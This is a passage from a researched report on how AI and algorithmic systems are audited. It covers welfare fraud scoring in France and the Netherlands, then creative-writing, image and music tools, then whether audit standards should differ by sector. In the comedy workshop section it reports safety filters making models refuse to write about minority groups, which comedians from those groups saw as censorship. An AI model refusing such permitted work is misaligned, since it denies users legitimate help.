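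The committee's working group expected single-parent households to make up about 50% of those investigated if CNAF checked the top 1% of households, and 40–43% if it checked the top 5%. An audit that measured only shares would record the change from 1% to 5% as an improvement, even though the number of single-parent households under investigation would rise from about 69,000 to between 276,000 and 297,000.

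The two sides also measure the algorithm's share of checks against different totals. CNAF points out that the algorithm accounts for less than 1% of its 31.5 million checks in 2024, most of which were automatic comparisons of data. The algorithm accounts for 6.5%, or about 160,000, of the 2.5 million checks in which an official asked for documents or met the claimant. The second figure is more relevant to concerns about the burden of being investigated.

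### How public audit offices work

A public audit office usually reports to a parliament or council, and its right to see government records lets it examine systems that journalists would need years to obtain. Its auditors mostly compare documents, interviews and tests with a list of requirements to check whether an organisation has control over what it does.

The Netherlands Court of Audit published a list of audit requirements for algorithms in 2021. It covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and the security of computer systems, and includes ethical questions in all four areas. In 2022, the court applied it to nine algorithms used by the Dutch government. The list is a general standard, since the same requirements applied to very different systems, including one that the police used to predict where crime would occur.

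Only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six had problems that included poor control over performance, possible bias and the risk of unauthorised access. The police, for example, had not checked their system for bias.

This method can show that an agency never looked for a problem, which is often the most useful thing to know. Lighthouse Reports had to ask CNAF directly to learn that the agency had never audited its earlier model for bias. But an agency can meet every requirement on paper and still have an unfair system. Amsterdam tested its model for bias, consulted outsiders and documented its choices, but the model still failed when it was used on real applications.

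Audit offices can also report that an agency lacks the data to test for fairness. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the Department for Work and Pensions had limited ability to test for unfair effects, partly because many claimants do not answer optional questions about their characteristics. An agency that promises not to collect sensitive data may protect people's privacy but make it impossible to find out whether it discriminates against them.

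### What courts ask

In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined personal data from many public bodies to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. The authorities had used it only in neighbourhoods they considered problem areas. The judges examined whether the law behind SyRI complied with the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows the state to interfere with the right to private life only where this is necessary and proportionate, and did not measure the system's error rate.

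The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the people concerned nor the court could check how the model worked. The judges concluded that the law did not strike a fair balance between the system's benefits and its intrusion into people's lives. They noted a risk of discrimination but did not find that discrimination had occurred.

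An auditor who lacks evidence usually reports no finding, but in the SyRI case the state had to justify the intrusion, so the missing evidence counted against it. Even an accurate score that treats all groups equally could fail this test if it used too much personal data for too little gain. The judgment did not forbid all risk scores, however, and Amsterdam went on developing Smart Check.

La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports a similar dispute in France, where 25 organisations have asked the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to ban CNAF's algorithm. The French ombudsperson sent the court an opinion confirming serious discrimination, and the campaigners expected a hearing in spring 2026. In April, CNAF was still promoting the new model as a more transparent way to target checks.

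The campaigners argue that giving someone a high score is an automated decision under EU data protection law, even if an official opens the investigation. CNAF replies that officials remain free to choose whether to investigate. The committee's minutes contain evidence for both views. Under the old model, officials left 37% of the files scoring 0.9 or more unchecked after a year, but they checked almost all of the top 1%.

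La Quadrature du Net adds that if the scores do not influence who is investigated, CNAF has no need to process the data of 32 million people to calculate them. This is a strong argument against the defence that the scores have no effect, but CNAF could still maintain that they are useful advice which officials sometimes reject.

The sides also disagree about what counts as discrimination. CNAF says it needs facts about income and family to calculate benefits. The campaigners accept that, but object to using the same facts to decide whom to suspect. An audit can measure how much a low income raises the score, but the judges have to decide whether the law permits this.

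### Better audits or no scores

Some people who worked on these systems think more testing could make them fair enough. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose biases Amsterdam had made no systematic attempt to correct. CNAF's director, Nicolas Grivel, told the CNAF (2025) ethics committee that basing benefits on what people declare leads to errors and fraud, and that fraud weakens the system for those who need it. On this view, someone has to choose which claims to check, and a score that auditors can inspect is better than a hunch.

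De Zwart and Amnesty International think the public sector should not use AI for such decisions at all. De Zwart considers it illegitimate to judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour. He also asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but haven't applied. An auditor who accepts the agency's goal and tests only the model would not raise that question.

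Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, takes a middle position. It would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without using characteristics such as gender.

Claimants' views deserve attention, and other people are bad at guessing them. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarises a study in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Offering a right of appeal increased recipients' trust only slightly.

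Amsterdam's experience partly supports both sides. The audit worked, since its tests found the bias and gave the city a reason to stop. But the city had followed nearly all the usual advice and still did not produce a fair or useful system, which should lower expectations for agencies that take less care.

Audits can also help determine whether to use a score, if they compare it with the alternatives. Random selection is the most useful comparison because it spreads the burden evenly and reveals the true error rate. According to Rotterdam's internal documents, its model was 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means the share of investigations that found something, 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 cases with the model and 210 with random selection. A city council could then decide whether 105 more cases justify making a migrant mother five times as likely to be investigated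 as a single Dutch man.

Caseworkers need the same scrutiny as algorithms. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

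## How AI is audited in creative work

Creative work has no correct output, and an artist may want a result that departs from the facts. Investigators can check a benefits claim against a bank statement, but they have nothing comparable for a poem. The motion-capture audit at least had a physical fact to check against, because the performers' bones had definite lengths.

People want different things from the same output. Suppose a program generates a song in the style of a living singer. The user wants it to be useful, and listeners want to enjoy it. The singer may worry that people will think she recorded it, and a songwriter may find his own melody in it. A single score would hide these conflicts, so auditors mostly measure each concern separately.

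### How image generators depict a culture

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, studied how image generators depict South Asia. They recruited 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. In focus groups, participants discussed what makes a depiction of their culture good or bad, then suggested prompts, the written requests that a generator turns into images. The researchers wrote 120 prompts based on these suggestions and ran each one through two of four models. Participants then discussed four images per prompt and identified three kinds of failure:

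- **Missing the subject.** A prompt for Heer Ranjha, a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, produced a man dressed like a monarch and no woman.
- **Defaulting to a dominant culture.** "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, and prompts about Bangladesh produced Hindi text.
- **Repeating stereotypes.** A prompt about people spending their day in Peshawar produced dusty streets and none of the city's old architecture.

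The study used only four images per prompt, so it can show that these failures occur but not how often. All the participants spoke English and 17 of the 36 were academic researchers, so poorer or rural South Asians might have objected to other things. The models are also several generations old.

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, looked at how people make such judgements. The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who observed that describing a wink as the closing of one eye leaves out what the wink means. The researchers asked 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India to write prompts about their own lives, judge the images alone, and then discuss them in four-hour workshops. Participants used five criteria:

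| Criterion | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka has the wrong shape |
| Missingness | Images of Sri Lanka, an island, never include a beach |
| Specificity | A sari is in a northern Indian style, not a Marathi one |
| Coherence | People go boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
| Connotation | Every Pakistani man has a beard, which suggests a Western stereotype |

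Only incorrectness has a clear ground truth. The other criteria depend on knowledge that participants often struggled to put into words, and people from the same country disagreed. In Pakistan, one participant thought showing women only in traditional clothes made the country look backward, while another thought Western clothes would represent a small minority. A participant from Kashmir pointed out that adding women in hijabs may increase diversity elsewhere but only shows more of the majority in Kashmir. A fixed diversity target could therefore make some images less representative.

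Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that workshops like these are slow and that their results are hard to compare between models. But an auditor can use them to decide what to count. Once participants have objected to the beards, the auditor can generate several hundred images and record how many of the men have beards. The count would be easy to repeat after each update, although people from the culture would still have to decide what share is acceptable.

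Text generators have similar defaults. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) tested a writing tool that Google DeepMind had built on its Gemini models. When writers deliberately left a character's background open, the tool tended to make the character white. One writer tried to create an evil mother, but the tool kept making her gentle.

### Expert tests of creative writing

Auditors usually ask people who know the craft to judge quality. For *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) worked with eight creative-writing experts to design 14 yes-or-no tests for short stories. The tests cover fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration, the four dimensions of an established psychological test of creative thinking. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 12 stories by professionals and 36 by language models, with three experts judging each story.

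The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with between 9% (ChatGPT) and 30% (Claude 1.3) for the models' stories. These models date from 2023, so the gap is now mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because an editor can learn more from knowing which tests a story failed than from an overall mark.

The experts often disagreed with one another. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

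kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two judges each pass half the stories. By chance alone, they would agree about 50% of the time. If they agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts averaged 0.41, and according to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), individual tests ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. The experts agreed more closely on how many tests a story passed overall.

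Low agreement between judges would be a serious fault in a test for hip fractures, but in creative work it may reflect real differences in taste. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that some variation in how people interpret language cannot be eliminated. An auditor can partly separate taste from carelessness by giving judges the same story twice, weeks apart. Ratings are unreliable if a judge reverses her own verdict, but two judges who each repeat their verdicts and still disagree probably value different things, and averaging their scores would hide this.

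### Readers and newer models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed how much the result depends on who is reading. They asked writers from leading American graduate programmes and three AI models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works. Then 28 writers with graduate training and 516 other people with a college education compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who or what had written them.

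| Judgements of writing quality | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models: odds ratio | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Prompted models: agreement (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned model: odds ratio | 1.87 | 5.42 |
| Fine-tuned model: agreement (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

An odds ratio above 1 indicates a preference for the AI. The ratio of 1.87 means that trained writers chose the AI excerpt only about 58% of the time. They strongly preferred human writing to that of ordinary chatbots, while general readers already leaned towards the chatbots. General readers barely agreed with one another, so their average preference is a poor guide to what any one of them would like.

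Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference. An audit of the standard model would therefore have provided little evidence about the version a publisher might use. The models in this experiment date from 2024, and the excerpts were too short to test whether a model can sustain a plot.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They collected 441 ratings from 115 volunteers on 100 AI stories and 100 stories posted by people on a Reddit writing forum. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human stories averaged 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI stories did significantly better on only two of the 11 qualities rated, authenticity and elaboration. After a strict correction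 for 11 comparisons, the difference in authenticity would no longer be significant and the difference in elaboration would be borderline.

This is weaker evidence of equality than it seems. Amateurs probably wrote most of the Reddit stories, and each story had only about two ratings. 91% of the volunteers were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian, so anyone who read the Italian versions was comparing AI writing with human stories worded by an AI.

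### Language models as judges

Human judges are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to rate creative work. Tutone and colleagues gave their 200 stories to Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model, without telling it who had written them. The model gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity, originality and four other qualities. For the human stories, its ratings of surprise had almost no correlation (0.01) with the volunteers' ratings.

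Google DeepMind had more success with Fabula. Mirowski and colleagues built an automated judge that rates a screenplay against 63 guidelines, most of them from storytelling textbooks. After they improved it, its preferences correlated with human annotators' preferences at 0.83. The two results are compatible because this judge compared screenplays from the same tool, while Llama compared human and AI writing. A model may be good enough to choose between two drafts from one system but too biased to compare that system's writing with people's.

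Even the better judge may reward the wrong quality, because it marks down inconsistencies, while several of the professional writers wanted the tool to surprise them. One asked for an "absurdity dial". *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) tries to reduce the influence of a model's taste by using a model only to extract facts from a story and fixed rules to decide whether the story passes. On these tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were strong on clarity and local consistency but tended to explain things too early in the story. The comparison comes from developers of a rival writing model, who also chose the tests.

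### Usefulness to comedians and screenwriters

A tool can write badly and still help a writer, so researchers also study how professionals work with it. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Love and colleagues held three-hour workshops with 20 comedians, half of them at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, filled in questionnaires and then discussed the experience.

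In one questionnaire, the comedians rated the chatbots on the Creativity Support Index, which combines scores for enjoyment, expressiveness and four other aspects of using a tool. The chatbots averaged 54.6 out of 100, where 90 is excellent and 50 is mediocre. All the participants already used AI in their work, so comedians in general might have given lower scores.

Safety filters sometimes made models refuse to write about minority groups, and the discussions revealed that comedians from those groups experienced this as censorship of their own lives. A safety auditor might count the same refusal as a success, and the index could not reveal this conflict. Whether an offensive joke mocks the powerful or the weak depends on who tells it and to whom, and a model usually has no information about either.

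The Fabula study involved 42 experts, mostly writers, performers and academics. They praised how the tool divided an idea into scenes, but some called its style "generic" and "corny". Novices and people from the film industry gave it the highest support scores, and theatre makers the lowest. One playwright objected that planning what the audience should feel was the opposite of his kind of theatre, which leaves a play open to interpretation. An average score for "writers" would therefore be misleading. Google DeepMind also evaluated its own product and recruited participants through personal networks, but its staff published the complaints and changed the tool in response to many of them.

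### Sameness across many users

A story can be good on its own and still make the culture duller if thousands of people receive similar ones. To detect this, an auditor has to compare outputs with one another. A common method converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The auditor then calculates the similarity of every pair and takes the average:

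average similarity = sum of the similarities of all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Three stories make three pairs, and if the pairs have similarity scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the average is 0.7. That average means little without a comparison group, because stories on the same theme share vocabulary no matter who writes them.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, compared very short stories that people wrote with and without ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were more similar to one another. Because each writer gained from using the tool, neither the writers nor an auditor who judged stories one at a time would have noticed the loss of variety.

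More recent work suggests one possible cause. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measured the perplexity of texts, which is how unpredictable they are to a language model. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next word or part of a word is as uncertain for the model as choosing among 20 equally likely options. Human continuations of stories from the *New Yorker* had a median perplexity of 22.5, which was higher than the median for any AI model's continuations.

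This is only indirect evidence of sameness, because a model could write a predictable love story for one user and an equally predictable war story for another. Unpredictability also isn't always good. Tutone and colleagues found that readers gave slightly lower ratings to less predictable stories. To test for sameness directly, an auditor would need outputs written for many real users, who bring their own ideas and chat histories. Sending the same prompt from a fresh account a thousand times may lead the auditor to overestimate the problem.

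### Passages copied from training works

Authors and publishers want to know whether a model can reproduce their books. In a typical memorisation test, the auditor gives a model the start of a passage and checks whether it continues with the exact words of the original. With access to the model's probabilities, the auditor doesn't have to wait for a copy to appear:

probability of the passage = probability of its first word × probability of its second word given the first × ...

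If a model gives each of the next 50 words a probability of 0.98, it will reproduce all 50 about 36% of the time. At 0.90 per word, it will do so about 0.5% of the time. Long exact matches are very unlikely to be coincidences unless the text is a famous quotation or a standard formula.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books 14 models had memorised. Most models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the researchers could extract nearly the whole book from its first few words. An average across all the books would have hidden this exception, which matters most to the book's author.

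A successful extraction shows that a model can reproduce a text, but courts still have to decide whether that infringes copyright. In the United States, a developer may argue that training was fair use, and whether that defense succeeds can depend on how the developer obtained the books and whether the model's output harms their market. A book may have been in the training data even if extraction fails, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues therefore think both sides in the lawsuits exaggerate. Closed models are harder to test because their providers may hide the probabilities or block long quotations.

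Memorisation tests can't detect imitation of an author's style. Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuned models wrote new sentences in a recognisable voice, and trained writers often preferred the results to human imitations. Copyright does not protect style on its own, but the researchers consider their result relevant to fair use because such text could compete with the books the models were trained on.

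### Who gets heard on streaming services

A musician's income depends partly on what a streaming service recommends. Auditors usually compare a group's share of the recommended songs with its share of a reference list, such as the service's catalogue. Suppose women recorded 30% of the songs in the catalogue but only 18% of those recommended. Their share of recommendations is 0.6 times their share of the catalogue. But if listeners already chose women's songs 18% of the time, the recommendations match existing habits. The auditor has to justify the choice of reference list, much as a hiring auditor has to justify the choice of error measure.

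The order of recommendations also matters, because a song at the top of a list gets more plays than one at the bottom. Those plays influence later recommendations, so a small disadvantage can grow. To detect this, an auditor needs repeated measurements, preferably from the accounts of real listeners.

AI-generated music adds another question, which is whether to recommend such tracks at all. The French streaming service Deezer detects and labels them, and keeps them out of its recommendations. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, gives the company's figures for October 2026:

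| Measure | Deezer's figure |
|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated tracks received per day | Nearly 90,000 |
| Share of all new tracks on peak days | More than 50% |
| Share of all streams | 1–3% |
| Share of those streams that were fraudulent in 2025 | Up to 85% |

The fraud consists of artificial plays that would earn royalties if Deezer didn't exclude them. If 85% of plays of AI tracks are still fraudulent, real listening to these tracks makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. This small share doesn't prove that listeners dislike AI music, because Deezer never recommends it. Many people also hear it without knowing. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but according to Deezer's own data, 57% of people do.

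All these figures depend on Deezer's detector, which the company also licenses to others and so has a reason to promote. An outside audit should measure how often the detector mislabels human music. If it wrongly flagged one human track in a thousand, Deezer would exclude up to about 90 human tracks a day from its recommendations. Detectors can also miss AI work. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, a leading text detector caught 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones.

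The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a way that machines can detect. The EU postponed this duty to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, although 80% of people in Deezer's survey wanted labels on AI-assisted music as well. Deployers must separately disclose deepfakes, but for plainly artistic or satirical works they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. Auditors can test whether a mark survives when someone converts or edits a file, but the mark helps listeners only if the streaming service reads it and displays a label.

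### Do creative tools need only light audits?

The case for light audits is that a dull story or an odd picture rarely injures anyone, and the user can discard it. Heavy requirements would also burden small studios and might discourage the experiments that artists value. This argument is persuasive when a novelist privately uses a chatbot to look for plot ideas.

The argument is less persuasive when the tool affects people who never chose it. Chakrabarty and colleagues spent a median of $81 per author on fine-tuning and generating enough raw text for a novel, about 0.3% of what their human writers would charge. The $81 excludes the work of turning the text into a publishable book. A study for CISAC, an international body that represents authors' societies, estimated that nearly 25% of music creators' revenues could be at risk by 2028. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and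 Dhillon, 2026), 21 writers discussed how they reacted to learning that they had preferred AI excerpts, and many saw a threat to their careers.

These losses are estimated or feared and have not been measured. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also cite a study of firms where AI changed creative workers' roles without replacing the workers. An audit of the outputs could not show whether the losses are happening, because the harm would come from the volume and price of the work, regardless of each piece's quality. Auditors would need data on commissions and earnings over time.

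A single output can harm a person by misusing their likeness. A convincing fake of a singer's voice may mislead her fans even if the song is original and well made. An auditor can test for this by asking a system to imitate real people who have not consented, then recording how often it complies and whether listeners recognise the people being imitated. Satire and parody would need separate treatment, or the audit would penalise legitimate jokes.

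Creative tools are also used in other fields. Developers took motion capture from games to rehabilitation, for example. Using a language model in another field doesn't require a new product. The same model that invents a backstory for a novelist can summarise a patient's record, where an invented detail could be dangerous. Automated judges can also be used in other fields. Tutone and colleagues warn that if journals use language models to review papers, the models may favour research that AI wrote. A light audit should therefore state which use it covers, so that a hospital or a journal can't treat it as approval for a different use.

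## Should audit standards differ by field of use?

A hospital that adopts a model novelists already use needs a new audit, but its auditor may not need a different audit standard. That depends on what the standard specifies, which can include the procedure, the quantities to measure, the pass threshold and the auditor's qualifications. Strictly, a pass threshold is an audit criterion, but many proposals for audit standards cover it.

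### One model in three fields

Suppose a company sells a model that reads documents and produces text and pictures. A hospital uses it to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. A welfare agency uses it to choose which claims to investigate, and a publisher uses it to illustrate children's stories.

| | Triage | Benefit checks | Story illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Map the decisions, test realistic cases, observe nurses | The same, but observe caseworkers | The same, but observe editors and artists |
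| Quantities | Urgent patients missed, nurses' responses to wrong advice | Honest claimants flagged, differences between groups | Stereotypes, copied images, sameness |
| Pass threshold | Very few missed emergencies | Few needless investigations | A limit on copying, but none for style |
| Auditor's special knowledge | Emergency medicine | Benefits law and the gaps in investigation records | Illustration, copyright and the cultures shown |

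The procedure changes least, although the publisher, unlike the hospital and the agency, has no correct outputs to compare with.

The threshold changes most. Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 1,000 patients are urgent cases, that 100 of the agency's 1,000 claims contain serious errors, and that the model performs equally well on both. Each organisation can choose a low or a high cut-off score:

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
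|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 3% |
| Urgent patients or faulty claims missed | 5 | 40 |
| Other patients or claimants flagged | 180 | 27 |

The hospital would probably choose the low cut-off, because a needless check takes a nurse a few minutes and a missed emergency can be fatal. The agency might choose the high one, because an investigation can delay money that an honest person needs for rent. If a standard required 95% sensitivity in every field, the agency would have to investigate 153 more honest people. Neither rate has any meaning for the illustrations.

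### The case for a common standard

People can compare two audits only if the auditors did similar work. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents and counted more than 28 approaches to auditing, aimed at 33 qualities. Verma and colleagues likewise report that existing frameworks differ in scope, metrics and method. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), part of a US government report on AI assurance, cites a complaint from the accounting firm PwC. PwC argued that without accepted standards, readers can't tell from the word "audit" how much work the auditor did or how qualified the auditor was.

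A common standard would also apply to uses outside any recognised sector, and a company that sells one product in three fields could reuse much of its evidence. The present variety of standards is a burden. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analysed more than 500 AI standards and warns that organisations struggle to choose between overlapping ones. NTIA calculated that just buying the international standards cited in its public consultation would cost over $1,700.

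*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a common procedure, the "criterion audit", modelled on financial auditing. An independent auditor checks a system against public criteria, each specific enough for the auditor to decide clearly whether the system meets it. The procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works and how people use it.
2. The company submits evidence for each criterion.
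3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report with a finding on each criterion and an overall opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate stating whether it passed.

The framework's developers used it for audits under New York City's hiring law. They wrote eight criteria on disparate impact, three on governance and three on risk assessment. The auditors of different parts are supposed to share what they learn. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor checking selection rates should ask whether the calculation accounts for page position.

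This is good evidence that auditors can carry out the procedure, but weaker evidence that one standard could work in every field. The developers derived the criteria from a single law about hiring, so an auditor of triage software would need new criteria. They also consider the method efficient enough for organisations with hundreds of algorithms, but give no figures on time or cost. A common standard is easier to apply in financial auditing because hospitals and publishers both keep accounts in money, while AI auditors have no common unit for a missed emergency and a stereotyped picture.

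In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) offer a shared vocabulary instead. They list 70 risks, drawing on their company Eticas's work with more than 50 AI systems in twelve sectors, including healthcare, policing and agriculture. They link the risks to 18 outside frameworks, so that one finding can serve as evidence under several of them.

This example follows one risk, the leaking of personal information, from a test to a grade. The figures come from a public benchmark of an early version of GPT-4, in which researchers put email addresses into the model's context and measured how often it revealed them.

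| Examples of disclosure shown to the model first | Addresses revealed | Severity, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The worst result determines the grade, so the model gets an E, the lowest. The average of 45% would have hidden that the model resisted the simplest attempt but failed after a single example. The thresholds also depend on how the information leaks. The highest severity starts at a rate of 30% for personal data memorised in training, and at 60% for data that a user has just entered. Galdon Clavell and colleagues justify the stricter limit by arguing that people don't know their data are in the training set.

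The taxonomy supports common names for risks better than common thresholds. Eticas's own method includes "sector annexes", which adjust the tests for sectors with distinctive problems. In regulated settings, even one leak may deserve a higher severity. Eticas publishes only 32 of the 70 risks and keeps most of its thresholds private, so two auditors could use the same name for a risk and still grade it differently. The company has tried the full process, from test to grade, on a public benchmark for only two of the method's five core areas, privacy and bias.

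### The case for sector standards

In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Frase (2023) argues that AI systems differ too much in their functions, outputs and data for one assessment method to be adequate. This supports using different methods, but not necessarily varying them by sector. A hospital may use both an image classifier and a chatbot, which need different tests, while a bank's chatbot may need many of the same tests as the hospital's. In the same paper, which is a research agenda, Frase also calls for methods general enough to adapt to many systems.

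Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, make a more detailed case, using the requirement in the EU's AI Act that high-risk systems be robust. The Act gives no metrics or thresholds. Tamponi and colleagues point out that "robust" means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. They compare two published studies of medical image classifiers:

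| | Kidney cancer in tissue slides | Signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Deliberate alterations meant to fool the model | Patients from a different population |
| Test | Six kinds of attack, each at three strengths | Train on images from China, test on images from the United States |
| Main measure | AUC before and after | AUC before and after |

An auditor told only to "test robustness" could choose either test and miss the problem that the other was designed to find. A standard for all of medicine would leave the same choice open, because both systems are medical. The comparison therefore supports standards for particular uses more than standards for sectors. But it doesn't prove that the two systems needed different tests. A tissue classifier can also be used on unfamiliar patients, and the one in this comparison was tested on slides from another source.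 A general standard could require auditors to consider both kinds of disturbance and justify leaving one out.

The need for expert auditors is a stronger argument for specialisation. In the hip-fracture audit, a radiologist spotted the link between the model's errors and abnormal bones, which a statistician would probably have missed. This supports sector-specific qualifications for auditors, but they could still follow a common procedure.

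Specialists can also write a poor standard. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* examines ASB 018, a 2020 American standard for testing software that interprets DNA mixtures from crime scenes. The standard covers one kind of software in one field, so it should have been able to set meaningful limits. Its drafters wanted each laboratory to establish which types of DNA sample the software could handle reliably. The researchers read five audit reports and found that all five could count as compliant, although none used the software's failures to limit the types of sample it should be used on.

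The reports had other gaps:

- **The user.** An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can distort the result. Two laboratories entered the true number instead. In an audit that did use analysts' estimates, the analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples.
- **The threshold.** One report accepted false negative rates of up to 16% as expected performance without having stated a limit in advance.
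- **The sample size.** To check whether repeated runs gave consistent results, one laboratory used a single four-person sample, while another used eight samples of varying complexity.

ASB 018 allowed all this because it requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and perform "sufficient" studies without defining either term. The researchers deliberately read the requirements as permissively as possible. Only one of the five reports claimed compliance, and three were older than the standard. The study therefore shows what the standard permits, but not how most laboratories behave. It is still a counterexample to the idea that a narrow scope guarantees a useful threshold.

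### General methods with sector profiles

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose combining general standards with a profile for each field. The general standards would define families of tests, the documents a provider must keep and the structure of the evidence. Each profile would specify the measures, operating conditions and thresholds for its field.

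A general standard might define how to test accuracy, performance under stress and calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases to which it gives an 80% probability of being positive turn out to be positive. The profile for triage would set a minimum sensitivity and specificity for a stated range of prevalence (the share of patients who need urgent care) and require good calibration in each demographic group. A rail profile could use the same tests with different limits, so laboratories would not have to learn a new method for every field.

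Prevalence matters because when urgent cases are rarer, a smaller share of flags is correct, as with the sepsis alerts at MetroHealth. A nurse who sees mostly false alarms may start to ignore them, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

Tamponi and colleagues also propose layers. They point to a tension in a report by the European Commission's research service. The service calls for a few general requirements, with sector rules only where strictly necessary, but it also calls for the general requirements to be clear enough for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues think such clarity is hardly feasible for robustness. Profiles would cover the specific uses, so the general standard would not have to.

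The layered approach fits the invented example well, since the procedure hardly changed between fields but the threshold changed a great deal. But nobody has shown that it works better in practice, and Bisconti and Galisai's paper reports no trial. It could also be slow, because an international standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, according to NTIA. If committees began the profiles only after finishing the general standard, auditors might wait six years for a threshold. Committees could avoid some of this delay by drafting both layers together and testing them on the same products.

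Bisconti and Galisai also warn that a medical regulator may assume the digital regulator has checked a safeguard, while the digital regulator assumes the medical regulator has. They recommend cross-training and cooperation. A list that assigns each requirement to a named authority would make such gaps easier to find.

### Standing boards in place of fixed rules

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, object to all three approaches when they rely on fixed documents. They argue that AI changes too quickly and that a growing number of inconsistent, outdated standards is actively harmful. Within about a year of its release, ChatGPT had a new underlying model and could interpret and generate images, so an audit standard written for the original product would not have covered much of the later one.

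One proposal is a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods and give guidance on hard cases, as the American accounting standards board already does when new accounting questions arise. Working groups would handle the particular risks of fields such as medicine and law enforcement, so the board could still set different requirements for different fields.

The board would rely more on principles than on detailed rules. A rule might require a company to announce that it used a particular safety test, while a principle would require it to reveal enough for outsiders to judge its testing. The company could then adopt a better test without waiting for a new rule. Manheim and colleagues cite accounting research that found audits were better under principles, but accept that AI auditing will also need some minimum rules.

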